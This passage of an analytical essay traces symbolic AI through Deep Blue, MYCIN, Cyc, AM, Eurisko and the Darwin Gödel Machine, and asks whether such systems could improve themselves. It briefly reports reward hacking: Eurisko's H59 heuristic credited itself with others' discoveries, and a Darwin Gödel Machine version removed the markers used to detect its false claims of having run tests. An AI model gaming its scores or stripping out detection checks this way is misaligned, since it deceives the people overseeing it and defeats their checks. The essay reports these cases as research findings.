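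Chess was Rich Sutton's first example in "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning. In speech recognition, he wrote, statistical methods had defeated programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks had replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover such contents for itself.

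People who cite Deep Blue as a warning about narrow AI are talking about the machine, which could only play chess. Sutton sees it as an early victory for generality because he is praising its search method. Minimax and alpha-beta also work for draughts, Othello or any similar game, once someone supplies the rules and a way of scoring positions.

Deep Blue is still an imperfect example for Sutton, because it had 8,000 hand-made patterns and help from several grandmasters. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu attributed its success to several causes, including the chips, the search extensions and the complex evaluation function. Sutton would have a clearer example if a fast program with almost no chess knowledge beat a slower one with extensive knowledge. Berliner's team came closest to testing this when they removed much of Hitech's knowledge to make a version called Lotech. Lotech gained 232 points from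 each extra ply, compared with 195 for Hitech. If the difference is real, search partly makes up for missing knowledge, but with 16 games per match, it could easily be chance.

Sutton contrasted general methods with human knowledge of a particular subject, and a better search algorithm can be a general method. Hippke summarises him as saying that computation matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two at most, a claim that Hippke's own experiments refute. The Stockfish results count against Sutton's actual argument only to the extent that the improvements were specific to chess. One reader of Hippke's post thought they were, and described them as a collection of fairly small chess-specific tricks. The search reductions Regan describes are more general, since they don't depend on the properties of particular chess pieces.

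The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the supposedly general methods still needed a great deal of human ingenuity, but in less visible places. For instance, people design image-recognition networks to recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture, because the networks do not learn to do this themselves. People also choose the structure for each new problem and collect and label enormous amounts of data, whereas a child needs only a few examples. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving at the old rate and that training large networks used far more energy than a brain does. He proposed judging a solution by everything it requires, including human thought.

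Brooks is right about Deep Blue, whose general search method was useless until people had designed chips and scoring rules around it. His points about cost also fit the measurements, since a method that needs ten times the computing for each fixed gain quickly becomes expensive. His argument is weaker as a forecast. Sutton claimed only that the winning designs are those that keep improving as computing grows, not that general methods need no designing. The language models that followed Sutton's essay are much better evidence for his claim than a chess machine could be.

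Sutton's lesson is little help to defenders of hand-built AI, because it supports only one half of the symbolic tradition, search, and counts against the other half, the attempt to write down what experts know.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), has since questioned how far this idea holds even for search. The paper restates the idea in general terms. Planning is a search through possible futures, and learning is a search through possible models of the world, so if search is the heart of intelligence, more computing power means more search and therefore more intelligence. The paper argues that giving brute-force search more computing power "fails in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess". It attributes breakthroughs to more efficient search, through better starting assumptions, rules of thumb, and estimates of a position's value that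 save the program from playing it out.

Brute force fails in chess if it means plain minimax, as the 535 years show. People have called Deep Blue's victory a triumph of brute force for almost thirty years, but they use the phrase more broadly. Although Deep Blue examined far more positions than any person could, pruning let it ignore nearly all the possible ones, and its evaluation function spared it from playing every line to checkmate. Genewein and colleagues are therefore right about chess, and Sutton could agree with most of what they say. They disagree with him where the efficiency comes from human knowledge of the subject, as much of Deep Blue's did.

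### Why computing power cannot make Deep Blue broader

The mildest of the three claims about scaling was that more computing power makes a one-task program better only at that task. Deep Blue's design alone shows that this is true of Deep Blue. Its input is a chess position, its output is a legal move, and its evaluation function adds up features of the board. A faster computer can change which move the program chooses and how quickly, but it cannot make the program accept a medical record or produce a sentence, because no part of the program represents either.

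With unlimited computing speed, a chess program could play perfectly. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so every line of play eventually ends if someone uses this rule. The program could therefore search every line to its end and determine with certainty whether each position was won, drawn or lost.

Perfect chess may not be very far above what programs can already do. Regan describes an argument for this based on the rating formula. If today's best program could draw one game in ten against any opponent, it would score at least 5% against a perfect player, which means the perfect player would be rated at most about 510 points higher. Nobody knows the real drawing rate, but any rate above zero would limit the gap in the same way.

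We can infer little about other symbolic systems from this verdict, because it depends on Deep Blue's inputs and outputs, not on the hand-written rules that connect them. The argument doesn't apply to a symbolic program that takes a broader kind of input. An automated theorem prover, for example, will work on any subject that someone can state in its logical language. On a faster computer, it may prove results in algebra and find faults in a chip design that were out of reach before, with the same code.

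Regan points out that for any program that runs in limited memory, a large enough chessboard can hold a position that is winning exactly when the program finishes with a chosen answer. A perfect player of giant-board chess could therefore settle questions about timetables or logical proofs, if someone first translated them into chess positions. Deep Blue could not do this on its 64 squares, and in many cases the searches would be hopelessly long. But the example shows that a program's range depends partly on what people can express in its inputs. Somebody still has to describe each new subject in a form that the theorem prover or the General Problem Solver can use, and a chess rating doesn't measure how much of that description people can write.

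## Whether the knowledge can be written by hand

Expert systems were the first large attempt to write such descriptions down. Their builders interviewed specialists, turned the answers into rules, and produced programs that sometimes matched the specialists at difficult work. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc to do the same for common sense. It is still the largest test of whether people can give a machine broad knowledge by hand.

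### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, had roughly 500 rules about infections. It reasoned by backward chaining, which means starting from the question and working back to the facts that would answer it. These three rules are simplified, but they follow MYCIN's style:

1. If the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient has weakened defences, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Pseudomonas*.
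2. If the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, then there is evidence of strength 0.4 that it is *Pseudomonas*.
3. If the patient is taking drugs that suppress the immune system, then the patient has weakened defences.

("Gram-negative" bacteria react in a particular way to a laboratory dye, and *Pseudomonas* is a common cause of hospital infections.)

The program's goal is to identify the organism, so it looks for rules that end by naming one and tries the first, checking its conditions in turn. No rule can determine the organism's reaction to the dye or its shape, so the program asks the doctor. The third rule can establish that the patient has weakened defences, so the program makes this a subgoal and asks about drugs. If the doctor had answered that the organism was gram-positive, the first rule would have failed and the program would not have asked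 about drugs.

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly a specialist thinks a finding supports a conclusion. Suppose the patient is taking the drugs and also has serious burns, so that both *Pseudomonas* rules apply. MYCIN combined two pieces of supporting evidence, a and b, with this formula:

CF = a + b(1 − a)

The first rule gives 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the distance to certainty. The second rule closes 40% of that gap, giving 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The order of the rules does not affect the result. A third rule of strength 0.4 would raise the total to about 0.86, and no number of such rules could push it past 1. The formula makes sense only if each rule contributes separate evidence, which becomes important as a rule base grows.

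### MYCIN and XCON at work

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside experts then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

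| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most experts approved | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

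The study shows that a few hundred hand-written rules could perform about as well as specialists on hard cases, though MYCIN's lead over the best specialist, two ratings out of 80, was too small to show that it was better. The doctors who treated the patients did as well as MYCIN by one measure, but they often prescribed several drugs where one or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to its thoroughness, since a rare disease stayed in the program once somebody had entered it. However, MYCIN worked from written summaries that people had prepared, so it did not have to examine patients. It never went into routine clinical use.

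XCON was a rule-based program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers as collections of parts that had to fit together. XCON took a customer's order, added anything missing, such as a cable, and worked out where each part should go. By one estimate, it saved Digital $40 million a year. But Digital kept changing its products, and Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day for a program that did one job at one company. The researchers found XCON's performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to modify.

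### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The main difficulty in building expert systems was getting knowledge out of specialists and into working rules, which took far longer than anything else. Builders called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They had to interview a specialist, write a rule, run it on test cases, and go back to the specialist when the program gave a clearly wrong answer. Specialists also disagree, so whoever writes a rule may have to choose between them. In one of the meningitis cases, four of the eight experts prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's treatment unacceptable.

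Sometimes the concepts themselves are the problem. A writer on medical computing in the London Review of Books describes a standard medical vocabulary that counts arteries as soft tissue. This seems reasonable if soft tissue means anything except bone, but it implies that an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, is a disorder of soft tissue, which no doctor would say. People disregard such conclusions because they know their categories are rough, but a program that applies the categories literally will reach them.

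Rules also affect each other. Suppose somebody adds a fourth rule to the three above, correctly saying that patients with serious burns have weakened defences. Before the change, a burned patient taking none of the drugs triggers only the second rule, and the evidence for *Pseudomonas* is 0.4. Afterwards, the burns also trigger the first rule, and the program reports 0.76. It has counted the same burns twice, although neither rule about *Pseudomonas* has changed.

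A program with 500 rules contains about 125,000 pairs that might interact like this, and one with 6,200 rules contains about 19 million. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to find the pairs that do interact. Boer and Sileno point out in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that a builder is lucky if such a clash causes an obvious error, because often the program just starts to behave unintelligently.

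The other well-known weakness was brittleness, or failure just outside the area the rules covered. In a case McCarthy described in 1984, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. That would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes such severe dehydration that the patient might die long before the course ended. Any doctor would have started with fluids. MYCIN had no rule about fluids and no way to detect that the case was outside what its rules covered.

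A computer a million times faster would have given the same advice about cholera, only sooner, because an expert system stops once it has applied all its relevant rules. The limit is a shortage of human labour to write the rules, and more of that labour is needed for every new subject and every change in the world.

### Cyc

Lenat, whose discovery program Eurisko had stopped producing new ideas, thought the solution to having too little knowledge was to write down much more of it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed in *CYC* to spend the next decade building a huge store of everyday facts and rules of thumb at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. They hoped this store would overcome brittleness.

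They also expected the work to become easier as the store grew. Builders of expert systems often saved time by copying a similar entry and changing the details. A store of a few hundred entries seldom has a good one to copy, but a store of hundreds of thousands usually would. They then expected Cyc to take over some of the editing by using analogies. Suppose Cyc contained an analogy between medicine and warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it also had a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could propose a medical version and make most of the substitutions without help.

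The Cyc team first planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. It soon realised that Cyc instead needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some examples. Nobody eats while asleep. Other people's noses are normally visible, but their hearts are not. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

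Even these statements need qualifying, because you can see someone's heart during heart surgery and you cannot see their nose in total darkness. The team therefore put every statement, or "assertion", into one or more contexts with stated assumptions, such as that the people involved are healthy and the light is good. They also dropped numerical certainty factors. Lenat wrote that the scheme became unmanageable when dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because they would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule narrowly override another. Cyc instead treated most assertions as true by default and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion.

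Contexts solved one problem, but their number created another. By 2010 there were more than 20,000, and Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran found that even a trained person could easily spend several minutes choosing the right one for a new assertion.

Lenat described the hand-written stage of his plan as priming a pump, and he kept expecting Cyc to start learning by reading soon:

| Year | Size of Cyc | What Lenat expected |
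|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Cyc would know enough to start learning by reading in about 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions, after a move to a new language | "Very high" hopes for machine reading and learning in the next ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by about 2011 |
| 2016 | More than 15 million assertions | Cyc was essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge |

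The pump never started. Lenat wrote with Gary Marcus in 2023 that people still checked each new assertion by hand before it went in.

Adding knowledge to Cyc by hand became only a little faster. Lenat reported that by 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years and produced roughly a million hand-made assertions, or one every twelve minutes at 2,000 working hours a year. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an archival history that puts the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or eight minutes and nearly $7 per assertion. Assertions added after 2015 seem to have been several times cheaper, but many of them probably recorded the rules of particular businesses, which are much easier to write down than common sense. These are crude averages, since the person-years also include programming and work for customers. Still, the rate at which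 people could add knowledge to Cyc grew far less than the speed of computers, which rose thousands of times over the same period.

### What Cyc could do

Cyc could answer questions that required connecting several facts, and it could show its reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its use at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was supposed to find suitable patients for a study and explain why it had chosen each one. The American government also used Cyc to organise information about terrorist groups, and banks and an oil company used it too.

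Cyc often made mistakes that common sense should prevent. It once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. When asked for a possible attack on the Hoover Dam, it suggested a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives. Each error is easy to correct by adding an assertion, but nobody can list such gaps before they cause errors.

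Cyc was worst at translating English into its own logical language, the ability that Lenat's plan depended on most. When researchers at the company tested it in 2006, only about half of its translations were right. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors confirmed what they meant by choosing from suggested interpretations. Reasoning was difficult too. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. The team eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, and in 2010 it switched off the most general one because the whole system ran faster without it. A faster computer would have helped Cyc reason, but only from what it had already been given.

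### Whether Cyc had a fair test

Cyc's defenders can fairly say that nobody outside Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, ever tested it properly. Cycorp published little and released only parts of the system. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that there was no systematic published evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. We therefore cannot say how much common sense it had. But the lack of evidence doesn't help the defenders either, because a company with a program that could read and learn would have had strong reason to demonstrate it. Davis suggested that even success at a task of Cycorp's own choosing would have improved Cyc's reputation.

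Defenders can also point out that customers kept paying Cycorp, which survived for decades when few AI companies of its generation did. Lenat said that the Cleveland Clinic project needed only 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of Cyc's total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in the system. If that is right, broad knowledge did carry over to a new subject, as he had predicted in the 1980s. But these figures come from Lenat, and some former employees suspected that narrower programs could have done most of the company's work. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, Cycorp's own representative described it as in effect the last large expert-system company.

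A third defence is that Cyc was still too small. Lenat's 2001 forecast implied that a typical person knows about 100 million things, more than three times as many as Cyc ever contained. At $7 each, 100 million assertions would cost $700 million, which a large technology company could easily afford, so expense alone does not rule out a hand-built store of common sense. But another attempt is unattractive because Cyc showed no sign of the promised change as it grew from one million assertions to 30 million. People were still entering facts by hand decades after Cyc should have been learning mainly by reading, so the plan failed the test that Lenat and Feigenbaum set for it in 1987.

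This is good evidence for the practical claim that no hand-built symbolic system will reach superintelligence with any computing power people could obtain. Cyc was designed for breadth, had long-term funding and ran for about forty years under a leader who believed in it throughout. But it was one project with one design, and outsiders could not find its mistakes or improve on it because it was secret. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) argues that the goal behind Cyc is still worth pursuing. Its proposals came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, and the version published in AI Magazine calls for an open framework in which many contributors would supply modules of knowledge under shared conventions. That would address the secrecy, but each contributor would still have to deal with rules that interact.

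### Language models as authors

Lenat had a strong argument for writing common sense by hand. To understand "The box is in the pen", a reader has to know that a box won't fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean an enclosure. Lenat claimed that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. A program therefore needed common sense before it could read, so it could not acquire common sense by reading, and people had to type it in.

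Language models learned to read from the statistics of enormous amounts of text, without anyone entering the knowledge by hand. They now routinely interpret sentences like this one. Lenat and Marcus conceded in 2023 that chatbots were often better than Cyc at understanding English. Lenat's plan required only that a machine read well enough to extract facts, though people may still doubt whether the models understand anything in a deeper sense.

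A language model can also write the knowledge down. In 2022 Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 generate millions of common-sense statements about everyday events, and trained a second model to discard the doubtful ones. The filtered collection was larger than the one people had written for the same purpose, and human judges found it more accurate. In 2025 Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues extracted about 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 for $14,000, which is roughly 50,000 times cheaper per statement than Cyc. The comparison favors the newer project because its statements are simple facts linking two things, while many of Cyc's are general rules that people had checked. Even so, the gap is large enough that writing the statements is no longer the expensive part of the work.

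When a language model writes the rules, checking them becomes the hardest part. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and a false rule does more damage than a false sentence because the program will apply it to every case it fits. A model that writes rules thousands of times faster than people also creates interactions between rules faster than people can find them. One remedy is to have a program test each new rule against known cases and reject those that make the results worse. This works well for problems with a clear right answer, such as delivery schedules or software, but much less well for common-sense knowledge.

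It is also uncertain how much of a model's ability can be turned into rules. Boer and Sileno observe that the search for broadly useful knowledge has moved from explicit lists of concepts to the internal workings of learned models, where the knowledge is hard to inspect. They consider recovering it in explicit form an unsolved problem. A model may use the word "pen" correctly in thousands of situations without being able to state rules that would let another program do the same.

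If somebody did manage to have a language model write the knowledge as rules, people could read those rules, and the system could run without the model. It would be fully symbolic, and faster hardware would help to build it by letting the model write and test more rules. The practical claim would then hold only for systems that people build by hand, because this system's knowledge would have come from learning.

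## Whether a symbolic program can improve itself

A symbolic program that wrote its own rules would not need people or language models to supply them. It would also fit Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires a machine that can design better machines. Such a program might start with one narrow skill, use it to improve its own methods, and then use the better methods to make further improvements. The case against symbolic systems assumes that no program can do this, so one working example would disprove that assumption.

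Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Suppose the first round adds 10 units of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds 10% more than the last, the total passes 11,000 after 50 rounds and keeps growing. A faster computer would finish the rounds sooner, but it wouldn't raise the limit of 20 in the first case. Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They add that runaway growth in natural systems usually meets obstacles and flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research done by AI.

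### How AM reached prime numbers

Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts, as his doctoral project at Stanford in the mid-1970s. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and 243 heuristics, and it had no concept of number. Each concept was a frame with slots for its definition, examples, related concepts and a score for its worth. AM also kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and rated each one by the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the highest rating and ran the heuristics that applied. These heuristics filled in slots, created new concepts or added tasks to the list.

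Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how AM got from lists to arithmetic. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal and loosened it into a test for whether they had the same length. Another heuristic, CANONIZE, then looked for a standard form that would make all lists of the same length identical. It replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for them.

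One of AM's simplest heuristics produced its most famous discovery:

*If some but not all examples of concept C are also examples of concept D, define a new concept for the examples they share.*

AM found that some, but not most, of the factorisations it had generated were pairs, so it made these a concept and examined the numbers they came from, which were the primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. A different heuristic restricted addition to prime numbers, and AM found that the results seemed to cover the even numbers. It had arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century but have not proved.

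Some of the credit belongs to Lenat, because AM produced lists of Ts and he recognised them as numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of a wider fault in AI research, that people built impressive programs without making clear what theory they contained. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In a reply in the same issue of the journal, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown said that most of the difficulties were miscommunications, but they admitted that the published account had left out some heuristics. This omission is serious because readers could not tell how much of each discovery was already in the rules.

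### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat thought at first that it needed new heuristics for the subjects it had opened up, so he planned a successor, Eurisko, that would treat heuristics as concepts and discover better ones. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that the early results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two blocks of code, an IF part and a THEN part, and some blocks were over a page long. Almost any change to them produced nonsense. Over six years he divided the code among dozens of small slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics.

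One of Eurisko's experiments on itself went like this:

1. A heuristic called H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything with such a record, so Eurisko added that task to its list.
2. H12 had a slot containing a quick test of whether it might be relevant, and the conditions in the test were joined by AND. Eurisko replaced AND with OR, which made the test easier to pass.
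3. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was not actually useful any more often.
4. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in the IF slot of a heuristic.
5. Eurisko tried these out cautiously and kept records of how they performed. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of one other.

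This is real self-improvement, though on a tiny scale. Eurisko also improved some of its ordinary code. In the Lisp programming language, EQ tests whether two items are the same object in memory, and the slower EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began swapping one for the other in its own program. A few of the swaps made it faster, but most of those to EQ introduced bugs. Lenat also let it change the code that controlled its overall operation, but those changes "always resulted in bugs".

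Other problems came from the scoring system. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat eventually found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, so he had to put a small part of the program where they could not modify it. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was machine-made too, and by luck Eurisko deleted it among the first.

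### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was at a war game called Traveller. In one version, players designed a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the better design usually won. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave Eurisko a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. It altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. The changes were random at first, but these rules increasingly guided them.

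The most general of these rules was to choose a design just short of the most extreme. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 slow, heavily armoured ships when the limit was 100, and it relied on many small missiles instead of huge guns. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed five, leaving it ahead by 81 ships to 15. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot. Eurisko won the national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a fast fleet that had no armour.

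Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He never entered a fleet that Eurisko had designed without him, so his figure is a personal judgement and the tournaments do not show what Eurisko could do unaided.

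He also said that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval warfare. Under the rules, damage to a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, so the ship could keep fighting as before. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

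### Why the discoveries dried up

Eurisko did less well at mathematics, where people had already found most of what was easy to find. After about 500 hours it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. The program never reached the point where its improvements kept producing more improvements.

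Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that Lenat explained this in three ways over about ten years. In his thesis, Lenat blamed AM's inability to invent new heuristics. In 1984, he and Brown emphasised how the program represented its concepts. In 1987, he and Feigenbaum argued that the real limit was missing common knowledge and "not what we expected (cpu time)". That last conclusion led to Cyc, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that ignorance had been an advantage in Traveller.

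The explanation based on representation is the most specific. Lisp can express many elementary mathematical ideas in a line or two, so small changes to a Lisp definition often produce another sensible idea. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. But AM built later concepts out of earlier ones, and the definitions grew to half a page. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, there are 8,000 expressions three symbols long but about 10 trillion ten symbols long. A program that makes nearly blind changes will often find useful short expressions but almost never a useful long one.

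Haase, who rebuilt much of AM and Eurisko at MIT, found a different fault. A program that can only combine its original 100 concepts in pairs has at most 10,000 combinations to try. To go further, it must build on the new concepts it creates. CANONIZE made AM's most important discovery but ran successfully only once, because it could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists and the "numbers" it produced had no structure for it to work on.

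Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of Lenat's explanations. He suspected that AM had started in a place where interesting concepts were common, so that neither the heuristics nor the Lisp representation mattered much. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations exhaustively, without heuristics. This suggests that AM's successes needed less intelligence than people had thought. It also makes the stall less surprising, because a program that does well where discoveries are plentiful may have no way to find them where they are rare.

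### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Lenat

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Both discussed Lenat's program Eurisko because it was the nearest thing to a real example.

Hanson admired Cyc and agreed with the reasoning that had led Lenat to it. He summarised the lesson of Eurisko as "architecture is overrated", meaning that programs learn slowly mostly because they contain so little knowledge. If that is right, ability comes from accumulating a lot of content, much of it from other people and other systems, and one program with a clever design would be unlikely to suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

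Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc afterwards. In his account, Eurisko "ran out of steam" because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. It changed itself blindly or by simple rules, without anything like an engineer's understanding of its own design. He therefore saw no reason to expect a program with that understanding to stall in the same way.

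Hanson's view depends on a diagnosis that Lenat had never tested, although the success of language models has since supported it better than Cyc did. Yudkowsky was right that we can learn little about better designs from one crude design. But he could make the same reply after any failure, so it gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. He needed other arguments for that, or a better program that did not stall.

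### From proof to testing

Eurisko often made itself worse because it had to try a change to find out whether it helped. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would avoid this, the Gödel machine. It starts with some ordinary method of solving problems, along with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and the goal it is meant to achieve. While the ordinary method runs, another part of the program searches for proofs about possible rewrites. It can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving this:

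expected success if it makes the change now > expected success if it keeps its present code and goes on searching

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later. So if its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. H59 would have failed this test, because adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries did not help Eurisko discover anything.

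Nobody has built a Gödel machine that makes substantial improvements to itself, mainly because the proofs are so hard to find. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 10 options at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Searching them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years, and a useful proof about a real program would be much longer. Good heuristics would shorten the search, but somebody has to supply them or the machine has to discover them, which was Eurisko's problem. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove from the axioms, so the machine would never make them. It is also very difficult to write accurate axioms for something as complicated as the real world.

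The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, drops the requirement for proof. It is a programming assistant made of ordinary code wrapped around a language model. The system picks a version of the assistant from an archive, has it propose and write a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one.

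After 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software faults had risen from 20% to 50%. Its improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that produced several solutions and chose between them. It gained much more than Eurisko did by editing its own code, and people did not select the changes each morning. But the old problem with scoring came back. When the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have run tests, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims.

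The system improved its tools, but the language model that supplied the ideas never changed. The gains show that testing can replace proof for some kinds of self-improvement, but not whether they would continue once the tools were as good as the model could make them. The system is also a hybrid, so it does not show that a symbolic program can improve itself without help from learning.

### Symbols, knowledge or speed

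The Darwin Gödel Machine makes it harder to blame the use of symbols for Eurisko's stall. It also works by editing explicit program code, and its code is far longer than the definitions AM could not handle. A language model proposes its changes, having learned from a vast amount of human programming which changes are likely to make sense, while Eurisko relied on a few simple operations such as replacing AND with OR. Missing knowledge is therefore the best explanation we have for the stall. However, the knowledge that helped the Darwin Gödel Machine was mostly about how to write programs and came from training, whereas Lenat had expected to supply general common sense by hand.

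Representation mattered too, since Eurisko's heuristics improved only after Lenat reorganised them. Slow computers probably mattered least. Eurisko used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the Traveller fleets and roughly ten times as much on chip design. Lenat had expected to run out of computing time before he ran out of discoveries, but he could not try the same program with thousands of times more computing.

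This can now be tested. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer using the name White_Flame found Lenat's files in a public archive of Stanford's old computers. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user ran Eurisko "with almost no changes". That user's release, *EURISKO* (seveno4), gives instructions for running it on a modern computer but no new results. If such a computer is 10,000 times as fast as Lenat's, it could repeat the 1,300 hours of work on Traveller in about eight minutes, and in a week do what would have taken his machine almost two centuries.

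The most useful experiment would run Eurisko with nobody removing bad heuristics and count the valuable ones it found over time. If the count levelled off early and a thousandfold increase in computing barely raised it, Eurisko had not stalled for lack of speed. If it kept making discoveries, Lenat gave up too soon. Running it again with random changes in place of its heuristics would test Dietterich's suspicion that the heuristics contributed little, and comparing unattended runs with runs that a person prunes every morning would give better evidence for Lenat's 60% figure. White_Flame also says that Lenat originally meant Cyc to supply Eurisko with knowledge. Connecting the two would be the most direct test of Lenat's final explanation, but the complete Cyc still belongs to Cycorp.

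## Whether unlimited computing power would remove the limit

Theoretical results about what an unlimited computer could do count against the claim that no symbolic search could reach superintelligence, even with unlimited computing power. Running Eurisko on a faster machine would not settle the claim, which is about what is possible in principle.

### What a symbolic program can compute

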